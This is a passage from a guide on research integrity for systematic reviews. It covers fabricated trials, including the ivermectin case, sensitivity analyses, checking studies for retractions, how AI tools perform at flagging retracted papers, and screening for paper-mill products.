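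Lyu and colleagues also cite an assessment that used the INSPECT-SR tool to check 95 trials included in Cochrane reviews. The assessors had some concerns about 24 trials and serious concerns about six. Journals had issued a retraction or an expression of concern for only two of those 30. Other investigators report in The BMJ that in 2019 they alerted journals to serious problems in 172 trials from one research group. More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of the 157 trials that the investigators could track. The other 135 had 1,989 citations in systematic reviews, guidelines and consensus statements.

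An undetected false trial could do more or less damage than a retracted one. People are more likely to notice an implausibly large effect, so the trials that escape notice may report smaller effects and change each pooled result less. They also stay in the literature for longer, and several modest fakes can support one another. VITALITY cannot show whether these factors outweigh the smaller effects. Its recalculated results may also be wrong, because the recalculation treats all the remaining trials as sound.

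### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Ivermectin is a cheap, safe drug for parasitic worms. In April 2020, researchers reported that it stopped the COVID-19 virus from replicating in the laboratory, at doses equivalent to 50 to 100 times those approved for people. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022) describes what followed.

The first suspect evidence was an observational study, a preprint posted that month that used hospital records supposedly held by a US company, Surgisphere. It reported that 1.4% of patients given ivermectin had died, compared with 8.5% of similar patients not given it. Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan physician and researcher, noticed that the data included three ventilated patients in African hospitals. At the time, doctors had identified only two COVID-19 patients in Africa, neither of them on a ventilator. Some of the co-authors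 took the preprint down, but by then Peru, Bolivia and other Latin American countries had recommended the drug.

Randomised trials then seemed to provide stronger evidence. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and colleagues posted one on the preprint site Research Square, according to CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021). Andrew Hill, a respected clinical researcher, pooled the available trials and presented a mortality risk ratio of 0.17, an 83% reduction in deaths. Hill had contacted the researchers behind the largest trials, and they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. By publication, additional studies had reduced the estimated benefit to 56%. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published the analysis, describes Hill's work in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin*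 (2022).

Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, was among the first to find serious problems in the Elgazzar trial. The researchers had put their data online in a locked file, and Lawrence guessed the password, 1234, according to The Medical Republic's *The watchdogs were asleep on the job*. He passed the data to Nick Brown, an expert on scientific fraud, who found values copied from patient to patient, including the misspelling "coguh" for "cough" (Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*). The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* that some patients appeared to have died before the trial began.

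The paper also contained a clue in its data on hospital stays, which ranged from 9 to 25 days in one group, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 8. With that range and mean, the standard deviation can hardly exceed √((25 − 18) × (18 − 9)), or 7.9. A standard deviation of 8 would require almost every patient to have stayed either exactly 9 days or exactly 25.

Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, shortly after Hill's meta-analysis appeared in print. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021) reports that Hill's team agreed to retract the paper and submit a new version without the trial. The revised analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), grouped the trials by risk of bias and, where possible, by checks on the raw data.

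| Analysis | Risk ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| First presentation, around January 2021 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35) |
| Published version, 2021 | 0.44 |
| Elgazzar trial alone | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) |
| Trials at low risk of bias, 2022 | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

The Elgazzar trial could not have produced the apparent benefit alone. In a rough fixed-effect calculation from the published intervals, it has 13% of the weight when combined with the low-risk trials. Its claimed effect was so extreme that adding it would still move the risk ratio from 0.96 to about 0.70, but the interval (0.42 to 1.17) would include 1. Other poor-quality trials contributed the rest of the apparent benefit. Sax says that many of the studies in the meta-analysis were highly flawed.

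A later meta-analysis, *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, shows the same pattern in 10 trials with 3,472 patients. It used odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when deaths are uncommon. The pooled odds ratio, converted from the log scale, was 0.51 (0.30 to 0.88). It was 0.35 in the trials at high risk of bias and 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) in those at low risk. *I*² for all 10 trials was only 29%, so a team relying on heterogeneity would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

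Fraud and poor methods may explain only part of ivermectin's apparent benefit. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* left out trials under scrutiny for fraud and found that the effect on deaths varied with how common strongyloidiasis, an intestinal worm infection, was in the region. Corticosteroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make this infection fatal, and ivermectin kills the worm. Ivermectin may therefore have prevented some deaths by treating the worm infection, not COVID-19. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19* concluded that ivermectin does not reduce the risk of death from COVID-19.

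### Testing and reporting a result's dependence on doubtful trials

A team should start with a leave-one-out analysis, which repeats the meta-analysis once for each trial, omitting a different trial each time. Most meta-analysis software can do this automatically. These are the results for the worked example:

| Trial left out | Fixed-effect risk ratio | Random-effects risk ratio | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
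| None | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.95) | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.16) | 71% |
| A | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.24) | 77% |
| B | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.91) | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.18) | 77% |
| C | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 0.75 (0.44 to 1.28) | 79% |
| Fabricated | 0.95 (0.74 to 1.22) | 0.95 (0.74 to 1.22) | 0% |

The fabricated trial stands out because omitting it removes both the benefit and the disagreement. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* used the same method and found that the overall result depended heavily on one trial, by Shakhsi Niaee and colleagues. Influence alone is no reason to exclude a trial, since a large, genuine trial can have just as much, but the team can use it to decide which trial to examine first.

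Leave-one-out analysis can also miss false trials that agree with each other. If the worked example had two identical fabricated trials, omitting either would leave the other, and the fixed-effect result would still be 0.77 (0.62 to 0.95). About 15% of the affected meta-analyses in VITALITY contained two or more retracted trials, and one contained 37.

The team therefore also needs a sensitivity analysis that removes all the doubtful trials together. It should state in the protocol how it will identify these trials, usually with a trustworthiness assessment, and which analysis will be the main one. The team should finish judging the trials before running the meta-analysis, or it may be tempted to doubt those that weaken the result it hoped for. If several trials share an author whose other work has proved unreliable, one sensitivity analysis should omit them all. Few reviews will need that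 analysis. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* found that 32 of 9,323 Cochrane reviews had pooled a study by an author with at least 24 retractions.

Trials that raise serious concerns should stay out of the main analysis, as INSPECT-SR's developers advise. Giving them less weight is a poor substitute, because nobody knows how large their bias is. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis* (2022), a statistician's blog post, makes this point about a pool of 29 ivermectin studies that produced an impressive risk ratio of 0.33 with a narrow interval. It advises throwing out the badly biased studies first.

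The team can then add the excluded trials back in a secondary analysis, so that readers can see what difference the exclusion made. *Network meta-analysis of different preoperative hormone therapies for improving postoperative complications*, a review of treatments before surgery in children, did this with a retracted 2015 trial. Every analysis should use the same statistical model, so that any difference in the results comes from the choice of trials.

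The report should give both results, each with its interval, numbers of trials and patients, *I*² and GRADE rating. It should also name each excluded trial and give the reason for excluding it. Both results belong in the abstract if they would lead to different decisions, because many readers and AI tools read only the abstract. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, 68% of the affected reviews had incorrect results in their abstracts.

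The difference is easier to judge in absolute numbers than as a change in significance. If 240 of every 1,000 untreated patients become delirious, the fixed-effect result with the fabricated trial implies 56 fewer cases per 1,000. Without that trial, the estimate is 11 fewer, with an interval from 62 fewer to 53 more.

Sometimes the sensitivity analysis leaves no trials to pool. One meta-analysis in VITALITY compared the risk of dizziness on droperidol and on placebo, and journals had retracted all eight of its trials. The original risk ratio of 1.01 had suggested that droperidol caused no extra dizziness. A review in this position should report that there is no trustworthy trial evidence on whether droperidol causes dizziness.

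## Checking whether a study has been retracted

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. A review team should check for retractions first, because the data are free and a short script can look up every included study in seconds. AI chatbots give wrong answers far too often to replace this lookup.

### Looking up each study

The team needs two identifiers for each paper, its DOI and its PubMed ID. A DOI is a permanent code that the publisher registers for an article, usually with the nonprofit Crossref. A PubMed ID is the number of the article's record in PubMed, the biomedical database of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM).

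The Retraction Watch database is the largest list of retractions. Staff compile it by hand from publishers' websites, other databases and readers' tips. Crossref bought it in September 2023 and made it free. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports that, at the time, Crossref's own records contained 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch's contained 43,000, for a total of about 50,000 distinct retractions. A tool that used only what publishers had reported to Crossref would have missed about seven in ten of these.

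Anyone can now download the database as a spreadsheet, which Retraction Watch updates every working day, or query it through Crossref's interface for computer programs. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* describes both methods and lists the columns. With the spreadsheet, a team can work through these steps:

1. Look for each study's DOI in the column for the original paper. A separate column holds the DOI of the retraction notice, and a search of that column will not find the study.
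2. Look for the PubMed ID in the same way, because either identifier can be missing.
3. If neither matches, compare titles, ignoring capitals, punctuation and added words such as "RETRACTED". A person should confirm each match from the authors, journal and year.
4. Read the column that gives the type of notice, which can be a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement.
5. Look up the same studies in PubMed, which gives a retracted paper the publication type "Retracted Publication" and links it to the notice.
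6. Save the matching rows and the date of the check.

The saved copy matters because retraction labels can disappear. The page for *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* lists a dataset of papers that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024.

A team that writes a script for Crossref's interface should first test it on a few known retractions. In Crossref's sample record, the publisher's entry gives the DOI of the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry repeats the DOI of the retraction notice. This may be an error in the sample, but a script that relied on the Retraction Watch entry would miss the retracted paper.

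Both databases are necessary because each lacks some retractions that the other lists. Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, searched the three databases for retracted publications from 131 leading medical journals. Together the databases listed 878, of which Retraction Watch had 93%, PubMed 86% and Web of Science 84%.

These figures somewhat overstate the databases' coverage. Of the 878 retracted publications, 382 were in anaesthesiology, which all three databases covered well. In the other specialties combined, Retraction Watch listed 88% of retractions and PubMed 78%, and in radiology PubMed listed only 17 of 33. The 878 also exclude any retraction that all three databases missed. Of the 63 publications missing from Retraction Watch, 24 were guidelines and 21 were research articles.

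False matches are less common. Sebo and Sebo checked a random sample of 99 entries and found that two were not retracted publications.

### When to repeat the check

A review usually takes more than a year, so a retraction check made on the day of the search can be out of date by publication. The team should check for retractions during the search, during data extraction, just before publication, and on a schedule afterwards.

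Suppose the journal retracts the invented trial of drug X ten months after the team's search. The first check finds nothing because the retraction notice does not exist yet. The second check also finds nothing if the team extracts the data before the retraction. The check before publication finds the notice if the team uses current retraction data. A reference file exported on the day of the search would still list the trial as a normal paper.

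When the first check finds a retracted paper, the team should keep the record and mark it as retracted. Otherwise, someone may add the paper again from another database. The team may also need the record to examine the authors' other trials more closely.

The scheduled checks matter because journals sometimes retract papers in large batches, so several studies in a review could be retracted at once. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, twice as many as in 2020. Over 8,000 of them came from one publisher, Hindawi. In April 2025 a single Sage journal retracted nearly 700 articles. A monthly automatic check is probably enough for most reviews, and nobody has to do anything unless it finds a match.

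A team can't assume that other authors have checked their references for retractions. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had been cited a year or more after the retraction.

### What a notice means

The team should read each notice, because journals retract papers for many reasons. Gracia tallied the reasons given for about 12,700 papers retracted before December 2022. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27% of the notices, paper mills or manipulated peer review in 22%, and duplicated or manipulated images in 17%. Plagiarism accounted for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. A plagiarised or duplicate report may contain genuine data from another paper, so including both papers would count the same patients twice.

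PubMed's label does not distinguish between misconduct and honest error, but Retraction Watch lists reasons, and a language model can help sort the notices if the team has many. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 each classified 16,663 notices as fraud, not fraud or unclear, and they disagreed on only 297. Two models can make the same mistake, so a person should read any notice that affects the review's conclusions.

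Sometimes the authors correct a retracted paper and the journal publishes it again. NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* gives the example of a trial of the Mediterranean diet for preventing heart disease, first published in 2013. The reviewer should follow PubMed's link to the new version and assess that one.

An expression of concern is an editor's warning that a paper may be unreliable, usually issued while an investigation continues. Many remain unresolved for years. Crossref cautions that the Retraction Watch data are less complete for these notices than for retractions, so the PubMed lookup is especially useful for finding them. The team should examine a study with such a notice closely and count it among the doubtful trials in its sensitivity analysis.

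### Where the lookup fails

A preprint has its own DOI, so searching for it may not turn up the journal version's retraction, and the preprint may remain online without a warning. The team should list every version of each study, including conference abstracts, and look up each one.

Partial retractions are also easy to miss. If a journal withdraws a single table or figure, NLM classifies the notice as an erratum. A trial could lose its main results table and still appear in PubMed as a corrected paper, so the team should read the errata for included studies as well.

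Publishers also use labels inconsistently. The information researcher Caitlin Bakker explains in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) that publishers may mark a paper "correction", "expression of concern", "erratum" or "retracted", and may use each label for many reasons.

These inconsistencies carry over into the databases. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the publications that at least one source listed as retracted, 21% were covered by another source that did not mark them as retracted. Scopus did not mark 32% of the listed publications it covered. Some labels were on the wrong document. Of 201 listed items the team examined by hand, 57% were retracted papers and 29% were retraction notices. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison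 to 11 databases and 85,392 items, and again found low agreement.

The US standards organisation NISO has written a recommended practice called CREC (Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern). It aims to get retraction information to people and machines promptly and consistently (Schneider, 2023, *Last call for public comments*). It covers what readers see on the page and the metadata that software reads, for both the retracted paper and its retraction notice. NISO published the final version in 2024. It should help if publishers follow it, but it is voluntary, and someone would still have to correct older records.

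### Why a language model cannot do this from memory

An AI model without access to newer information will miss any retraction made after its training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends.

Older retractions are a problem too, because the training text often contains the paper without the retraction notice. Gracia searched peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200 of them, or about a third. In health and biology, the share was about 48%. For 79% of a sample of the retracted papers found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

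Language models seem to recognise few retractions from memory, even widely reported ones. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights and no internet access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When a model recognised a retraction, its explanation was often wrong.

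Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. Given the full text, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times. That was 0.11% of the usable answers, but almost half the answers were missing or in the wrong format. Given only titles and abstracts, they made this mistake 28 times.

These results suggest that a model's answer from memory is of little use. Suppose journals have retracted two in every 1,000 papers in a field. If a model recognises 15% of the retractions and wrongly flags 0.06% of sound papers, about a third of its "yes" answers will be right. A "no" lowers the probability that the paper is retracted only from 0.20% to 0.17%. Both answers would be less useful for obscure retractions, which a model is even less likely to have learned about.

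### Why retrieval helps only if the label stays with the paper

A system that retrieves documents can solve the problem by also looking up their current status, but it has to give that status to the language model along with the text. Thelwall's set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When given the full text, the models identified these papers as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

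Gracia found the same pattern with official corrections to European Union laws. When given the original and corrected wording side by side, five models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as chance. When the wording came with its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so in only 65%. This task was easier than noticing a retraction in a long document because Gracia asked the models directly which version applied.

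Existing tools often drop the retraction label before it reaches the user. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested several in June 2025 and reported the results in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. He used a famous retracted paper and a 2020 paper that its journal had retracted with little publicity. Ai2 Scholar QA mentioned the famous retraction but missed the other, probably because it relied on discussion of the retractions in other papers. Undermind missed the famous retraction but mentioned the lesser-known one. It mentioned a retraction only when the title in its database included the word "RETRACTED".

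Tay found that some tools summarised the paper without a warning, although their records correctly labelled it as retracted. A tool's written answer may therefore omit the retraction even when its search results show a red banner.

AI tools can also miss retractions in uploaded files. ChatGPT with the o3 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised a PDF of the retracted paper without a warning, even when the publisher had stamped "RETRACTED" across its pages. A review team that uploads PDFs to an AI tool for data extraction should therefore look up each paper's retraction status separately. Tay recommends that developers find the DOI in each uploaded file and check it automatically.

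### How AI tools performed in tests

The broadest comparison of tools is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026 by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. They asked each tool every question twice.

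| Tool and version | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or list without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
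| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The three tools designed for research did worst on the direct questions about retracted papers. Labenbacher and colleagues think this may be because the tools rely on databases that are not regularly updated. The three tools also included retracted papers in their overviews or lists more often than most of the chatbots did, so deliberate exclusion of those papers probably doesn't explain the poor results.

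The team tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only healthcare and returned information on only some of the papers. It performed well on the overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles. Clinicians should not rely on it to check whether a paper is still valid.

The scores are imprecise because the study used only 15 papers. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's 53% runs from about 30% to 75%, so the study can't reliably rank the leading chatbots. Most of the papers were also famous, which probably made the task easier. A tool could also avoid an error in the overviews by failing to find the paper. The study is good evidence that free tools in mid-2025 were unreliable, but it can't show how paid or newer versions perform.

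Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers from 132 references. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with very many retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other authors with the same surname and initial, which suggests that their answers partly reflected Boldt's reputation.

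Another team, which included Thelwall, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to judge the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or serious concern, and that most of the papers received high scores. The team did not ask about retractions, because an ordinary user probably wouldn't.

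### What newer tools may do better

No published test appears to cover late-2026 models with web access, so how often they miss a retraction is unknown. They may well do much better than earlier models. In Tay's tests, the deep-research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the web at length before answering, found even the quiet retraction, because Retraction Watch had written about it. But a model that searches the web doesn't necessarily look for a retraction notice, and it may give a different answer if asked again. A database lookup is free and gives the same result until the data change.

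Adding retraction data also helps AI research tools avoid citing retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In a repeat test in August, it cited only five.

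The makers described different practices at the time. Elicit said that it removed papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and was still adding other sources. Gracia found that OpenAlex marked 392 of 397 papers from the Retraction Watch database as retracted. Ai2 said that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied only that it did not claim to be completely accurate. Tay reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers.

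These practices may have changed since, so a buyer should ask which retraction data a tool uses, how often it updates them and whether it checks uploaded files. The buyer can also test the tool with a few retracted papers from the relevant field, including at least one that is recent and little known. The test questions should not mention retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes making such tests routine by scoring AI research systems on how often they cite retracted papers as support without a warning.

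### What a clean result is worth

Even a perfect lookup misses most false papers, because journals never retract them. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5% had received a correction of any kind. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill products that Richardson and colleagues traced.

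The benefit of the check is therefore modest. If 5.8% of the papers on a topic are false and journals have retracted 28.7% of those, removing the retracted papers lowers the false share to about 4.2%. In a review of 40 studies, the expected number of false ones falls from 2.3 to about 1.7.

Retraction can also take many years. The *Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010. *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on the cause of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease in 2024. The delay is a particular problem for reviews of new treatments, because most of the trials are recent. A team that finds no retraction notice should record that it found none and the date it checked, then check whether the study is genuine.

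## Screening for paper-mill products and predatory journals

Journals have retracted only a minority of suspected paper-mill products, so a review team has to look for the rest itself. It can examine each paper for signs of mass production and check whether the journal does any real peer review. Both checks are quick, but they are wrong so often that a team should use them only to decide which studies to examine closely.

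### Signs of mass production

Paper mills save money by reusing material, and most of the signs come from this reuse. Tortured phrases are the easiest to spot. They appear when someone runs copied text through synonym-swapping software to get it past a plagiarism checker. The software doesn't recognise technical terms, so "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Hardly any honest author would write either, so even one such phrase is good evidence of disguised copying, though it doesn't show that the data are invented.

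Mills also reuse templates, changing little from one paper to the next except the gene, the molecule and the type of cancer. Scancar and colleagues describe near-identical figure legends, weak justifications for the research, and sections that don't fit together. A single paper of this kind can pass for dull but ordinary science, and The BMJ points out that mill products are scattered across journals and people usually scrutinise them one at a time.

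Reused images are another sign of a paper mill, as in the audit of animal studies of brain haemorrhage. An honest laboratory can mix up its own pictures, but that explanation is much less convincing when the same picture appears in papers by unconnected authors.

Readers can also check some details in laboratory papers against reference databases. To measure a gene or switch it off, researchers use short strands of DNA or RNA whose sequence matches that gene. If the printed sequence matches a different gene, or none, the experiment could not have worked as described. Readers can also look up cell lines, which are cells that laboratories grow and share, because some are not the type of cell their name suggests. Honest scientists sometimes mistype sequences or buy the wrong cells, so these errors do not prove fraud, but they do make the result doubtful.

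Screening software can give very different results. *Use as Directed?* (2025) compared two programs on the same 1,500 papers. PCLDetector found potentially problematic cell lines in 48 papers, while SciScore flagged only one paper. When the researchers looked up each cell line that SciScore had extracted, they found problems in 14 papers. SciScore omits this lookup because of concerns about false positives, so a report with no warnings is only weak evidence that a paper's cell lines are sound.

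Other signs appear in the author list. Mills sell authorship, often to people who have never worked together. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* treats such unlikely co-authorship as a sign in itself. According to research cited by Scancar and colleagues, one Russian mill sold publications to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. Mills also often cite their own products, possibly for customers who pay for citations.

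Mills may also bribe editors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes a tool that looks for past collaborations between authors and the editors who handled their papers. The tool found over 10,000 papers from two publishers that broke the journals' rules. Many of these cases may be careless rather than corrupt, so a past collaboration alone is weak evidence of bribery.

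Formulaic papers based on a single public dataset are harder to judge, because the data are usually real and there may be no images or reagents to check. The *Frontiers in Medicine* editorial *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* reports that the journal has rejected some as mill products. These included papers based on the US health survey NHANES and papers using Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses inherited genetic differences to test whether one thing causes another. The main danger is a chance finding, so a reviewer can check whether the authors explain why they chose the exposure, disease and survey years, and whether they wrote down their plan before the analysis.

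No single indicator can identify a paper-mill product, according to Chemistry World. One commercial tool, from Cactus Communications, checks 25 elements of each paper.

### A classifier trained on retracted cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues tested whether software could recognise mill papers from their titles and abstracts alone. They collected 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database linked to paper mills, and an equal number of presumably genuine papers. They trained BERT, a small language model, on this collection, keeping an eighth of it for testing. The model scores how closely each sentence resembles mill text and uses the average score to decide whether to flag the paper.

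The second test used papers from a different source, lists of suspected mill products that experts in image manipulation had compiled.

| Test papers | Mill papers caught | Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original set | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Image experts' lists and new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

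The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had reported for wrong gene sequences or cell lines. Scancar and colleagues had not given the model any information about those errors, so this result is good evidence that the model detects more than features peculiar to one list of papers.

The actual false-alarm rates are probably higher than reported. Scancar and colleagues took their genuine papers from four elite journals, Nordic institutions and the most cited Taiwanese research, to avoid including undetected fakes. Only 101 of the 2,202 genuine papers came from Chinese institutions, and all of those appeared in the elite journals. The study doesn't show how often the model would flag an honest but unremarkable paper from a provincial hospital, which resembles none of these groups.

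The model flagged almost 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 36% of those from China, 20% from Iran and 2% from the United States. It also flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer, but under 2% of those on epidemiology. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the flagged share passed 10% in 2022.

A flag means only that the title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Scancar and colleagues call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". The flagged paper may come from a mill, but it may also be a legitimate paper that a mill copied, or the work of honest authors who imitated a mill paper without knowing its origin. The model's output includes no explanation, so a reviewer cannot check why it flagged a particular paper.

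Scancar and colleagues left out papers classified as clinical trials because they expected mills to use different templates for them. This matters for reviews of treatments, because the model's accuracy may not apply to randomised trials, and a trial it doesn't flag could still be fake.

### Publishers' shared screening

Publishers have information that a review team lacks, such as whether a manuscript was submitted to several journals at once. About half of these duplicate submissions come from paper mills, according to Chemistry World. Publishers have to compare submissions with their competitors to catch the duplicates, and the publishers' association STM launched its Integrity Hub in 2022 partly for this purpose.

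The Hub also runs a paper-mill checker that combines signals from sources including PubPeer comments and the Retraction Watch database (Science Editor, 2024). Integrity specialists at the publishers contribute to a watch list of fake domains and email addresses (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Research Integrity Hub*, 2024). The duplicate checker at first compared only details such as titles and abstracts. Elsevier has developed a newer version that compares the full text (*A community driven boost for research integrity*).

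By September 2025, more than 35 publishers were screening 125,000 papers a month through the Hub and intercepting about 1,000 of them (0.8%) for suspected mill activity, according to STM (2025). The publisher Wiley's own service flagged 10% to 13% of manuscripts in a pilot (The Publication Plan, *The paper mill problem*, 2024). Much of the gap may be because Wiley's figure counts flagged manuscripts while the Hub's counts intercepted ones, and the journals also differ. Neither figure measures how many mill papers got through or how many honest authors the screening delayed.

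The Hub's figures come from the publishers that use it, and no one seems to have measured its accuracy independently. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) covers a more detailed report on publishers' work, but STM commissioned that report, which drew on interviews or other input from 18 integrity experts at 13 organisations. It acknowledges that only a small fraction of the world's thousands of publishers take part.

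The Hub also covers only part of the literature. It screens 125,000 manuscripts a month, a rate of 1.5 million a year, and journals will reject many of them. Publishers put out 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026). A review team therefore can't assume that anyone screened a given paper, especially an older one.

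### Why so many flags are wrong

Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of mill papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of genuine ones (its specificity). These figures sound reassuring, but the share of flags that are correct also depends on the prevalence, *p*, which is the share of papers that come from mills:

share of flags that are correct = 0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

For 1,000 papers, the results are:

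| Prevalence | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Flags that are correct | Mill papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27 of 30 | about 48 of 970 | 36% | 3 |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% | 10 |

At 3% prevalence, most flags are wrong because genuine papers far outnumber mill papers. Catching every mill paper would raise the share of correct flags only from 36% to 38%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 74%. The false-alarm rate is therefore the most important figure to ask a vendor for, and the vendor should have measured it on ordinary papers from the relevant field.

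The share of correct flags also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain for Scancar and colleagues' model. At 3% prevalence, about 40% of the model's flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate were 4%, and about 73% if it were 1%.

In a review of 40 studies at 3% prevalence, the tool in the example would flag about three, of which on average only one would be a paper-mill product. A team that excluded every flagged study would lose nearly two genuine studies for each paper-mill product it removed. These losses would be concentrated in particular countries and topics, because flags cluster by both.

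A second sign can help a great deal. A flag from this tool multiplies the odds that a paper is a mill product by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05). If a second check were equally accurate and independent of the first, a paper that failed both would have a 91% chance of being a mill product, even at 3% prevalence. But two programs that both read the abstract are not independent, since the same stock phrases may trigger both. A wrong gene sequence or a copied image adds much more evidence than a second program of this kind.

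### What to do with a flagged study

If a paper is flagged, someone should read it in full, preferably a person who doesn't know how the study affects the pooled result. The reader should look for specific errors that others can confirm. They can use BLAST, a free search tool run by the US National Library of Medicine, to see which gene a printed sequence matches, and check cell lines against public registers of misidentified ones. They can also search PubPeer for comments, run the figures through duplicate-detection software and see whether the authors have published anything else on the subject.

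If these checks turn up a serious error that the authors cannot explain, the team should exclude the study and state the error in its report. If the only evidence is the wording, the team can ask the authors for their data and ethics approval, keep the study for now, and count it among the doubtful studies in a sensitivity analysis. A flagged randomised trial should go straight to a trustworthiness assessment, which is designed for trials.

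The report should say that the team could not verify the study, and avoid calling it a paper-mill product unless the evidence is very strong. Publishers follow a similar rule, at least officially. Three journals now use Scancar and colleagues' model to screen submissions, and their editors don't reject a manuscript just because the model flags it.

### What a journal's status can show

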